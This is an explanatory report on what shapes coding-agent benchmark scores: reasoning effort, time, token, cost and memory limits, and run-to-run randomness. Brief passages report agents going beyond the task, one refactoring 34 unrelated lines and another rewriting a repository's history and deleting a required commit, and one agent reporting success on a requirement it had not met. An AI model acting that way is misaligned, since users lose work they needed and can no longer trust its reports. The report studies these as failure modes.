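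### From high to xhigh on one application

Reliability can change a lot even when the average score changes little. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had Claude agents repeatedly build the same application from one detailed specification. The application was a web page where team members post and discuss notes about their work. A human evaluator checked 14 criteria, from starting the software to moving a card between columns. A trial was perfect if everything worked without a corrective prompt.

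The main comparison used Opus 4.7 at high and xhigh reasoning effort in three setups, with six trials of each combination. At high effort, 5 of 18 trials were perfect (28%), compared with 16 of 18 (89%) at xhigh. A fourth setup, which Mehta added later and reported separately, showed no gain.

| Setup | Perfect at high | Perfect at xhigh | Median cost at high | Median cost at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
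| Basic | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $3.06 | $3.33 |
| With a browser-testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $4.34 | $5.59 |
| With a long design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | $4.28 | $5.17 |
| With a short design prompt (added later) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | $4.14 | $4.73 |

The average score in the main comparison rose only slightly, from 41.0 out of 42 at high effort to 41.8 at xhigh. Mehta's rubric gives three points for a criterion that works at once and two for one that works after a single correction, so a fault repaired in one attempt loses only one point. The 18 trials at each level contain 252 criterion checks, and the agents needed 16 corrective prompts at high (about 6% of checks) and 3 at xhigh (about 1%). A perfect trial has to get all 14 criteria right the first time, so this modest improvement per criterion produces a large increase in perfect trials. Benchmarks that require every test to pass can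 magnify small improvements in the same way.

Most of the faults at high effort appeared when the evaluator installed the software or built its container. With the design prompts, some also came from the agents' more elaborate interfaces, especially when users dragged cards between columns. With all four setups included, the share of perfect trials still rises from 25% to 71%.

The difference in the main comparison is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison covers only one model building one application, and Mehta didn't assign trials to conditions at random. In the basic setup, output was about 46,000 tokens at high and 45,000 at xhigh, so the improvement didn't come from writing more. It is unclear what the agents did differently at xhigh.

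### Why a score can fall at high effort

When scores fall at higher effort, the best-supported explanation is that the agent changes more than the task requires. In an example from FrontierCode developer Cheng-Yuan Lee, reproduced by The Decoder, Opus 5 solved a task at low effort by changing one character. At xhigh, it made the same fix but also refactored 34 lines of surrounding code. A user might welcome the cleanup, but FrontierCode penalizes it because a maintainer would have to review unrelated changes.

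Anthropic tested this explanation by adding a short instruction to stay within the scope of the task, and Opus 5 recovered its performance on most of the affected tasks. If it had been running out of time or losing track of the problem, the instruction probably would not have helped much. Opus 5's scores on Frontier-Bench, which keep rising up to xhigh, also support the explanation. Anthropic left the instruction out of its official results, so the published curve still includes the fall. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol also peak at medium on FrontierCode, and adding the same instruction would be an easy way to test whether the cause is the same.

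Time limits are another possible cause. A model that thinks longer before each step may run out of time before it finishes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a 2026 paper on research tasks, agents often timed out at max in trial runs, so the researchers used xhigh instead. Timeouts also depend on the harness. Anthropic found that Terminus-2 had 2.7 times as many timeouts as mini-SWE-agent at xhigh, because of how it waits for commands to finish. Sun and colleagues used Terminus-2 with a time limit on each task, so timeouts may have contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 85.4% to 82.0%. Repeating the test with longer limits could show how much they contributed.

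Limits on tokens and spending can have a similar effect. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, Sun and colleagues capped each reply at 32,000 tokens, half of what Anthropic suggests as a starting point for Opus 5 at xhigh. They also followed the benchmark's rule that a correct solution costing more than $5 counts as a failure. Both limits are more likely to affect a model at high effort, so they could partly explain a flat or falling curve in that experiment, even if the model's solutions improved.

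Long trials can also exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. When the conversation no longer fits, the harness has to shorten it or end the trial. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, it averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. Running out of context could lower scores at high effort, but confirming this would require counting the affected trials at each level.

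Extra work sometimes causes a failure. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote a repository's history and removed a commit that the grader required, while its trial at a lower level passed. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest level checked its result against a numerical requirement and reported success, but the result did not meet the requirement when graded. Sol's low-effort trial passed. These cases show how a failure can happen, but one trial per level is too few to show that more effort made failure more likely.

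### How much of a fall is chance?

By chance alone, a model can fail tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving a task at both high and xhigh effort. With one trial at each level, the probability that it succeeds at high and fails at xhigh is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Out of thirty such tasks, about six would be solved only at high and about six only at xhigh, even though effort had no effect.

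GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench. It lost eight tasks and gained five when effort rose from high to xhigh. If each of those 13 tasks had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues also examined DeepSWE results with four trials per task and found losses at rates comparable to chance. In single trials, a user will often see higher effort fail on tasks solved at lower effort, as they report, but this does not establish that higher effort made those tasks harder for the model.

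A drop of about a point between neighboring effort levels, like Opus 5's on Frontier-Bench, is therefore weak evidence of a real decline. Kimi K3's 7.9-point drop on Terminal-Bench is larger, but it comes from single trials, and the model did best at max effort on the corrected SWE-bench Pro tasks. Opus 5's decline on FrontierCode is more convincing because a change aimed at one cause removed most of it.

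### What an extra dollar buys

More reasoning effort may not be worth the cost even if scores keep rising. The marginal value of each increase in effort is the number of points gained divided by the extra cost per task. Opus 5's results on Frontier-Bench allow a rough calculation, because Anthropic reports that the model wrote 19% fewer output tokens at high effort than at xhigh, and 64% fewer at low.

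Suppose each task takes 400,000 output tokens at xhigh effort, which cost $10 at Opus 5's price of $25 per million. The output would then cost $8.10 per task at high effort and $3.60 at low.

| Step | Points gained | Extra output cost per task | Points per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero to low | 25 | $3.60 | 6.9 |
| Low to high | 14 | $4.50 | 3.1 |
| High to xhigh | 5.4 | $1.90 | 2.8 |
| Xhigh to max | −1.4 | unknown, but positive | below zero |

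The $10 is an assumption, but a different figure would change every value in the last column by the same factor. Moving from high to xhigh gains far fewer points than moving from low to high, but it also costs less, so the gain per dollar is nearly as large. Xhigh is therefore probably worth considering for anyone who finds high worth the extra cost over low. Max costs more and brings no measurable gain. The calculation leaves out input tokens, which can make up a large part of an agent's bill, so the actual gains per dollar would be lower.

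The average also doesn't show how much is spent on tasks that a model solves at every effort level, where anything above the cheapest level adds cost without adding points. Sun and colleagues found that going from low to xhigh on such tasks in Terminal-Bench multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Sonnet 5. On SWE-bench Pro, Sol's cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Some of the extra money pays for checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both low and xhigh, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

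One way to avoid this is to start every task at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the result fails a check. Compared with always using xhigh, this policy raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Terminal-Bench by 5.6 points and cut the cost by 17.4%. All eight models solved more tasks this way, but the total cost rose for four of them. Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt, which would help even at the same effort level. The policy also needs a reliable check, such as a complete set of tests, which everyday coding often lacks.

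## How do limits on time, tokens and computing resources change scores?

An agent that works harder also comes closer to the limits of its evaluation budget, which is the time, tokens, money, computing resources and attempts it may use. Evaluators have to set some limits, since an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise run forever. When a trial reaches a limit, a task that the agent could have solved may end as a failure.

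### What happens at each limit

| Limit | What it counts | How a possible success becomes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock limit | Real time since the trial began | The harness stops the agent while it is still working |
| Total token limit | Everything the model reads and writes | The agent has to submit unfinished code |
| Output cap | Thinking and visible text in one reply | The reply breaks off, perhaps before the command that would have completed the fix |
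| Turn limit | Calls to the model or its tools | An agent that works in small steps runs out of steps |
| Dollar limit | The price of the tokens | The agent stops early, or a correct solution doesn't count because it cost too much |
| Processor and memory | The hardware available to the container | A build runs too slowly, or the system kills the container |

Benchmarks differ in how they score unfinished work. Terminal-Bench runs its tests on whatever the agent has produced when time runs out, so an agent that has done the job and is only rechecking it can still pass. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that 11.8% of timed-out trials passed. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science competitions, is stricter and counts a trial that overruns as a timeout even if the agent has already written a submission file.

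Token limits most affect agents that take many steps, because the harness resends the whole conversation with every call. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 turns the model has re-read about 2.5 million tokens, and after 100 turns about 10 million. Epoch AI's allowance for cached text on SWE-bench Verified is accordingly large, at 20 million tokens. This agent would exhaust it at about turn 142, after using only 284,000 of its 2 million uncached tokens.

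A dollar limit favors cheap models by design, but its effect also depends on the harness. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) gives agents $3 per task to write and update software tests. It also recalculates the scores for a $1 budget by counting every task that cost more as a failure. On writing new tests, this lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 70.6% to 44.2% in Claude Code and from 59.5% to 18.8% in SWE-agent, another harness. Two agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less.

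Whether the agent knows about the limit also matters. SWE-bench Pro has an official low-budget setting of 50 model calls and $2 per attempt. *Scrouting* (2026) examined the code of SWE-bench Pro's harness and found that no prompt mentions the budget. When the calls run out, the harness submits whatever changes exist. Epoch AI's harness, by contrast, shows the model how many tokens it has left after every turn.

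Telling a coding agent how much of its budget remains can raise its score considerably. In a test reported in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), these reminders raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by 18.6 points, to 55.4%, with a budget of 50 tool calls per task. An agent that doesn't know the limit can spend its last calls reading files and have no fix to submit.

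### How a deadline can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A eventually solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks, but only 30% within an hour. Model B eventually solves 50%, and 45% within an hour.

| Time limit | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 60% × 0.5 = 30% | 50% × 0.9 = 45% | B, by 15 points |
| Ample time | 60% | 50% | A, by 10 points |

Both rankings are correct. A overtakes B at some point after the first hour. If B has found all its solutions by then, A draws level when it has found five sixths of its own. Someone who sees only the one-hour scores can't tell whether A is unable to solve the remaining tasks or just needs more time.

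A trial may run slowly because of the provider's servers rather than the model itself. If the model writes 300,000 tokens, the trial takes 50 minutes at 100 tokens per second and 83 minutes at 60 tokens per second. With a one-hour limit, the same model writing the same text would finish at the faster speed and time out at the slower one. Higher reasoning effort can also cause a timeout by making the model write more tokens. At 100 tokens per second, 500,000 tokens take 83 minutes.

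According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 through its ordinary production service so that the score would reflect realistic speeds. A slower connection to the model means fewer completed steps per task. Outside evaluators have less control over connection speed. Anthropic's engineers have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the servers respond more slowly when busy, but they have not measured the effect.

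One partial remedy is to stop the clock during delays the agent didn't cause. *CheckerBench* (2026), whose agents write programs that look for bugs in other code, counts time when the model is responding or a tool is running, but not time spent waiting in a queue for the model or a machine. A model that generates text slowly still loses time under this rule.

Models with similar scores can take very different amounts of time. On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70.0%, both in the Terminus-2 harness, but GPT-5.5 took 38 minutes per task and Opus 4.8 took 8. A shorter limit would probably have lowered GPT-5.5's score by far more than the three-point gap between them.

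Excluding timed-out trials doesn't solve the problem. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) reports high pass rates for the tasks on which no trial timed out, but cautions that these may be the easier tasks. In the example above, scoring only the trials that A finished within an hour would leave out the tasks on which A needs more time.

### What happened when Terminal-Bench agents got more time

Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had its own time limit, estimated by the person who wrote the task. Buchanan and colleagues examined failed trials on version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, and found that more than half of those trials had timed out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code, although the models also differed between harnesses. These figures exclude trials that failed because of infrastructure faults, about 27% of the original total.

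An agent that times out might still have failed with more time. The team reran some of the agents with up to 32 times the original limit. Nearly all the timeouts disappeared, except among the small Qwen 3.5 models, and every agent in the comparison solved more tasks. Scores then leveled off, at a lower level for small models such as Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B than for the larger ones. The agents therefore failed most of the remaining tasks even with ample time.

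The extra time also narrowed the gap between harnesses. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. With the longest limits, most of GPT-5.4's gap closed and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank to 5 points. Most of Codex's advantage therefore came from speed, because the models could solve the tasks in either harness but often ran out of time in Terminus-2. Both models ran at xhigh effort, which makes timeouts more likely.

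Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard rules of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The score rose to 92.1% after Anthropic raised the time limit to four hours, about four times the usual length, and applied the repairs that became version 2.1. With the same changes, GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, so the gap widened from 13.7 to 16.8 points.

Since Anthropic changed the time limits and the tasks together, the extra time can't take credit for the whole gain. A rough split is possible with the results of Buchanan and colleagues, who ran 19 agents on both versions at the default limits. The straight line that best fits their scores is

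score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

By this formula, the repairs would raise an agent's score from 82% to about 87%, so the longer limits would account for about half of Mythos Preview's gain. Individual agents can deviate a good deal from the line. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code was more than 7 points above it.

How agents use extra time depends on the task. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent writes tasks that must be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. Raising the limit from 45 to 180 minutes increased Kimi K3's score from 0.184 to 0.541. To judge how hard a task is, the agent has to run the other model on a draft, check the pass rate and adjust, and 45 minutes left little room for this. The two sets of runs also differed in some other respects, but a nearly threefold increase is hard to explain without the extra time. The longer limit also changed which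 kind of task the agent did best on.

More time can also improve one aspect of the work without improving another. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) describes agents writing tests that use mock objects, which stand in for parts of a program. The average share of their Java tests that ran successfully rose from 10.5% with 60 seconds to 92.4% with 600. But the score for how closely the mock objects matched the behavior they should imitate barely changed between 300 seconds (83.6%) and 600 seconds (84.0%), and two related measures fell slightly.

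### Agents plan around the deadline

A time limit can change how an agent works as well as interrupt it, since many agents know how long they have. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 long tasks in software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing. An agent has between 4 and 18 hours for each task and earns a score from 0 to 100% based on how well its solution performs on hidden cases.

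The team ran six models at eight time limits, from 1/128 of the full time up to all of it. The order of the top two models changed as the limit increased. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. They were level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led 54.6% to 44.2% with the full time.

Astra works until the deadline at every time limit, and each doubling of the limit adds about 5 points to its score. Fable 5.2 stops after 82% to 88% of the allotted time, even when the limit is 128 times longer. For the Claude models, a doubling adds about 2 points at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest.

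Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra at the full time limit by using 211 million tokens per task, compared with Astra's 89 million. At every token count that Astra's runs reached, Astra scored higher, so a token limit in that range would have made Astra the winner. The ranking therefore depends on which resource evaluators limit, as well as how strictly they limit it.

Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same tasks and tools with different time limits, to separate the effect of knowing the deadline from the effect of reaching it. With a limit of eight hours instead of four, Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an electric aircraft design task and 7.1 points higher on a storm surge forecasting task. None of the runs reached its limit, and most runs with the eight-hour limit finished in under four hours. With the four-hour limit, the model often stopped work on the aircraft after about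 an hour. Raising the limit to sixteen hours added another 10.8 points on the aircraft task. GLM-5.3 worked equally long and scored the same with an eight-hour limit as with a sixteen-hour one.

Rerunning agents at several limits is expensive, so evaluators sometimes run them once with a generous limit and then count the solutions produced within a shorter time or at a lower cost. *CheckerBench* and *TestEvo-Bench* use this method. It correctly measures how fast the agents were in those runs, but an agent given a real deadline of 20 minutes might skip some checks and submit sooner, so its actual score could be higher or lower than the recalculated one.

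Evaluators and users can also divide the available time among several attempts. On five of the OWE-Bench tasks, Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, keeping the short run that did better on the practice cases. The long run scored 5.7 points higher on average. It would still have led by 3.4 points if they had kept the short run with the higher hidden score. Work on these tasks is never complete, so an agent can almost always use more time. On tasks with a definite end, such as fixing one bug, a second attempt may help more.

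### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processors

An agent can also fail because its container is too small. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because containers crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

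The cause was the way Anthropic's system enforced the memory and processor values that come with each task. Software that runs containers has one setting for the resources it reserves for a container and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the task's value, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a trial. The official leaderboard ran on another company's service, which let containers briefly exceed their allocation.

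Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource configurations, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The strictest was the original setup, which the company calls 1x. The most generous had no upper limit at all. These are the three configurations for which it gives the most detail:

| Resources | Trials with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
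| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3x | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No upper limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

If resources had no effect, the probability of a difference at least as large as the 6 points between the extremes would be below 1% (p < 0.01).

Between 1x and 3x, the additional memory mostly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate did not rise measurably. Based on the trial records, Anthropic explains that most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. A small gain is still possible, because scores in this range varied by almost 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance or to a real effect.

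Above 3x, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the increase. The rest came from agents using approaches that the smaller containers could not support, such as installing large libraries, starting many processes or running memory-intensive test suites.

In the task `bn-fit-modify`, the memory limit determines which of two approaches leads to a pass. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. This works with generous memory, but with tight memory the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which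 needs far less memory.

Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, though the size varied. It did not rigorously test other companies' models. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score there by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten trials each.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the computing resources reserved for each task and the limit at which the system kills the container. The gap between the two should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at either end differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the reserved amount met this condition, and Anthropic later used it for Mythos Preview. It also advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.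 The 3-point threshold is a rule of thumb from one benchmark, and a benchmark with lighter tasks may need a smaller one.

For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues raised resource limits that had been too tight, giving the reference solution and its tests at least 1.5 times what they needed. Other reasonable approaches may still exceed these limits. On the three tasks where they changed only time or memory, average pass rates rose from 75.0% to 86.7%, from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%. Most of the large gains in version 2.1 came from fixing tests that had rejected correct work.

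### How current benchmarks set their limits

For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's approach, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran the calibration experiments. The agents first had far more time, memory and processing power than they were likely to need. The team then chose lower limits that did not affect the final scores. Frontier models rarely or never reach the resulting eight-hour limit, so timeouts now have little effect on most leaderboard entries.

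Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run (about 65 million per trial), compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5 (about 20 million per trial). It sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the output cap on its replies. The team had not turned on the setting that raises this cap to 128,000 tokens, and suggests that doing so might have helped.

Sonnet 5 scored only 12.4%, but it is unclear how much the limits contributed to that score. High token use alone doesn't explain it, because the newer Sonnet 5.5 used 19.4 billion tokens on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and came second with 61.8%. Rerunning Sonnet 5 with the higher cap would show whether its low score reflects the model or the configuration.

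The change in resources is one reason the release was called 4.0 rather than 3.1. The team couldn't tell from stored files what an agent would have done with more time or memory, so it had to run the agents again. Under its numbering rules, a change that requires new runs gets a new first number. A change that affects only the third number, such as a correction to the documentation, leaves existing scores valid.

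Epoch AI tries to set token limits high enough that they don't affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, it has seen models reach its current limits only in unusual cases, such as an agent repeating the same steps in a loop. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. Because it changed all three together, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the limits. Epoch AI treats the earlier results as a separate version and leaves them out of its main chart.

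The limits on SWE-bench Pro depend on who runs it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents a setup with 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes per task. These limits are much looser than the official ones of 50 calls and $2, and readers can account for the difference only because both setups are public.

FrontierSWE gives agents the most time. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task on the first version. Version 2 has 34 tasks of up to 20 hours each, and Epoch AI reports that every model attempts each task five times, at its highest reasoning effort and in the benchmark's own minimal harness, proximus. Testing one model can therefore take up to 3,400 hours of agent time. The leaderboard shows the average time and cost per task next to the score, along with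 the best and worst of the five trials.

### Generous or tight limits?

Generous limits are better for measuring what a model can do. With a tight limit, a score also reflects the speed of the servers and the size of the container, and it can become outdated when a provider speeds up its service, even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic makes this argument about Terminal-Bench 2.0, saying that short limits could hide real progress, especially in models that think for a long time. In safety assessments, which estimate what a model could do with enough resources, a limit that cuts off work that would have succeeded would be misleading.

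Tight limits give a more practical measure of what a model can achieve at a price or by a deadline that users accept. *TestEvo-Bench* notes that developers update tests routinely, so an agent that costs $3 each time may not be practical. *TML-Bench* gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds, on the grounds that quickly producing a reasonable first solution and improving it step by step are different abilities. A generous limit can hide the first ability, because a fast agent gains nothing by finishing early.

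Generous limits also favor agents that can make use of large resources. *BeyondSWE* (2026) compares many combinations of models and harnesses and finds that higher spending did not reliably go with higher scores. Scores rose with token use at first and then leveled off or fell, as agents in many long runs repeated searches and attempted repairs that failed. Hard tasks and struggling agents both lead to long runs, so a higher limit might still help a given agent. But the results suggest that budget size explains only part of the difference between agents.

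Buchanan and colleagues propose setting a minimum budget that allows a known solution to work, then checking how much scores change with larger budgets. This is more informative than a single limit but multiplies the cost of an evaluation. A cheaper compromise is to allow plenty of time and publish when each solution arrived and what it cost, so that readers can estimate scores at shorter limits. Agents such as Opus 5.5 adapt to the time they have, so evaluators would need to confirm those estimates with a few runs under a short deadline.

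## Why do identical runs differ, and what do repeated attempts measure?

An evaluator can run a benchmark twice with the same model, effort level, harness, limits and tasks and get two different scores. The runs diverge because of how the software picks each token, how the provider's servers do arithmetic and what happens in the container. Each difference usually starts small, but it can grow over a long trial because the agent reads back everything it has written.

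### Why temperature 0 is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text.

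Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, received the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

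The difference comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's calculations contain many sums, and their order depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together, which varies with how busy the service is. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities on a busy server and a quiet one.

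These differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer. In another answer to the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Near ties are common in reasoning models, and longer reasoning creates more chances for them to change the text.

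Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and number of simultaneous requests. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of the scores (the typical distance between a score and the average) was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of only 30 math problems, and 1.67 points on a set of easy coding problems. With 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations fell to zero and 0.37 points.

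Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation partly to processor cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines disputes this, because the calculations that produce a model's output give identical results whenever the server processes an identical batch of requests. In a test that supports its view, the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out the same. In another test, with a smaller model, the fix increased the time needed for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. Someone who evaluates a closed model through the company's service can't make this change and has to expect some variation.

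The container also adds variation. A command may finish just before a timeout in one trial and run past it in the next. The Terminal-Bench team reports that version 4.0 has less of this noise than version 3.0 because fewer trials end in timeouts or errors. Most remaining errors are model refusals and replies that exceed the output cap.

### How one token can lead to a different outcome

Answering "Queens" instead of "New York City" makes little difference in a chat, but a similar split in an agent's trial can change which file the agent opens. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from two trials of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task is to add a way to loop directly over the pages of Django's Paginator, which divides long lists into pages.

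The model's reasoning was identical in both trials for 93 tokens. At token 94, it continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first trial and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. The model then searched only the file `django/core/paginator.py` in the first trial and the whole `django/core/` directory in the second. The harness added each command's output to that trial's conversation, so the model had different information in the two trials from then on.

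In the first trial, the agent edited the correct file but inserted the new method in the wrong place. This caused a Python syntax error, and the agent failed the task. In the second, the agent studied the surrounding code more closely, found the right place and passed.

One pair of trials can't prove that the narrower search caused the failure, because the agent made other choices before it placed the method. Restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 would be a better test. Such early splits are typical. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trials by DeepSWE-preview, a coding model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark. The median first difference came at token 5 with the model's recommended temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, the effects of a typical split therefore had almost the entire trial to build up.

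### Ten runs of every agent

To measure how much this changes scores, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview, which is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents, and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. They ran each model in two harnesses, a minimal one they wrote called nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They also tested each model at its recommended temperature and at 0. With ten runs of each of the 12 configurations, the study covers 60,000 trials and 25.58 billion tokens.

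The table gives the average score over ten runs, in percent, followed by the standard deviation of a single run in points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
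| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. If a developer changes a prompt, reruns the benchmark once and gains 2 points, the gain is weak evidence that the new prompt is better.

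Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs, and in four of them the standard deviation was higher. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

Even a fully deterministic agent's score would depend partly on luck. The agent would take the same path through each task and get the same score on every run, but a trivial change, such as an extra space in the prompt, could send it down a different path. Determinism is useful for finding bugs in a harness, but estimating how often an agent succeeds requires several different attempts.

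### Does the spread carry over to frontier models?

The models in this study scored between 16% and 64%, when the best score on the same benchmark was about 81%. A stronger agent's scores might vary less from run to run.

Only tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails contribute to run-to-run variation. If *p* is the agent's chance of solving a task, the task contributes *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for a task that the agent always or never solves, and highest when the chance is 50%. With *N* tasks, and assuming that luck on one task is independent of luck on another, the standard deviation of a single run's score is

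SD = √(average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is also half the share of tasks whose outcome changes between two runs, so it is easy to estimate. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), three models each attempted a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks twice under the same settings, and 12% to 20% of the tasks changed outcome. At those rates, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.4 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks, in line with what Bjarnason and colleagues measured. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the standard deviation would be 3.0 to 3.9 points.

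The size of the benchmark may therefore affect the variation between runs more than the strength of the model does. Frontier models solve more of the old tasks on every run, but evaluators now use far fewer tasks, and harder ones on which success is uncertain again. The margin of ±3.1 points on Claude Opus 5.5's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score is consistent with this. If that margin is a 95% interval for the average of five runs, a single run has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, more than twice the median in the 2026 study of weaker models.

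*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on current models. It ran seven models five times each on 100 tasks that engineers had written for the benchmark. The 95% intervals for run-to-run variation were between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 2.2 points for a single run. These figures are fairly low partly because the benchmark gives partial credit. A trial that completes most of a task scores almost as much as a perfect one, so small mistakes lower the score less than on a pass-or-fail benchmark. If only trials with full credit are counted as passes, Opus 5.5's results suggest a standard deviation of about 3 points.

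A handful of runs gives an unreliable estimate of how much a model's score varies. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of the seven models, at ±0.4, but also the most variation within tasks, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points across trials. Variation of that size on 100 independent tasks should move the overall score by at least 1.7 points from run to run, so its five totals were probably close together partly by luck.

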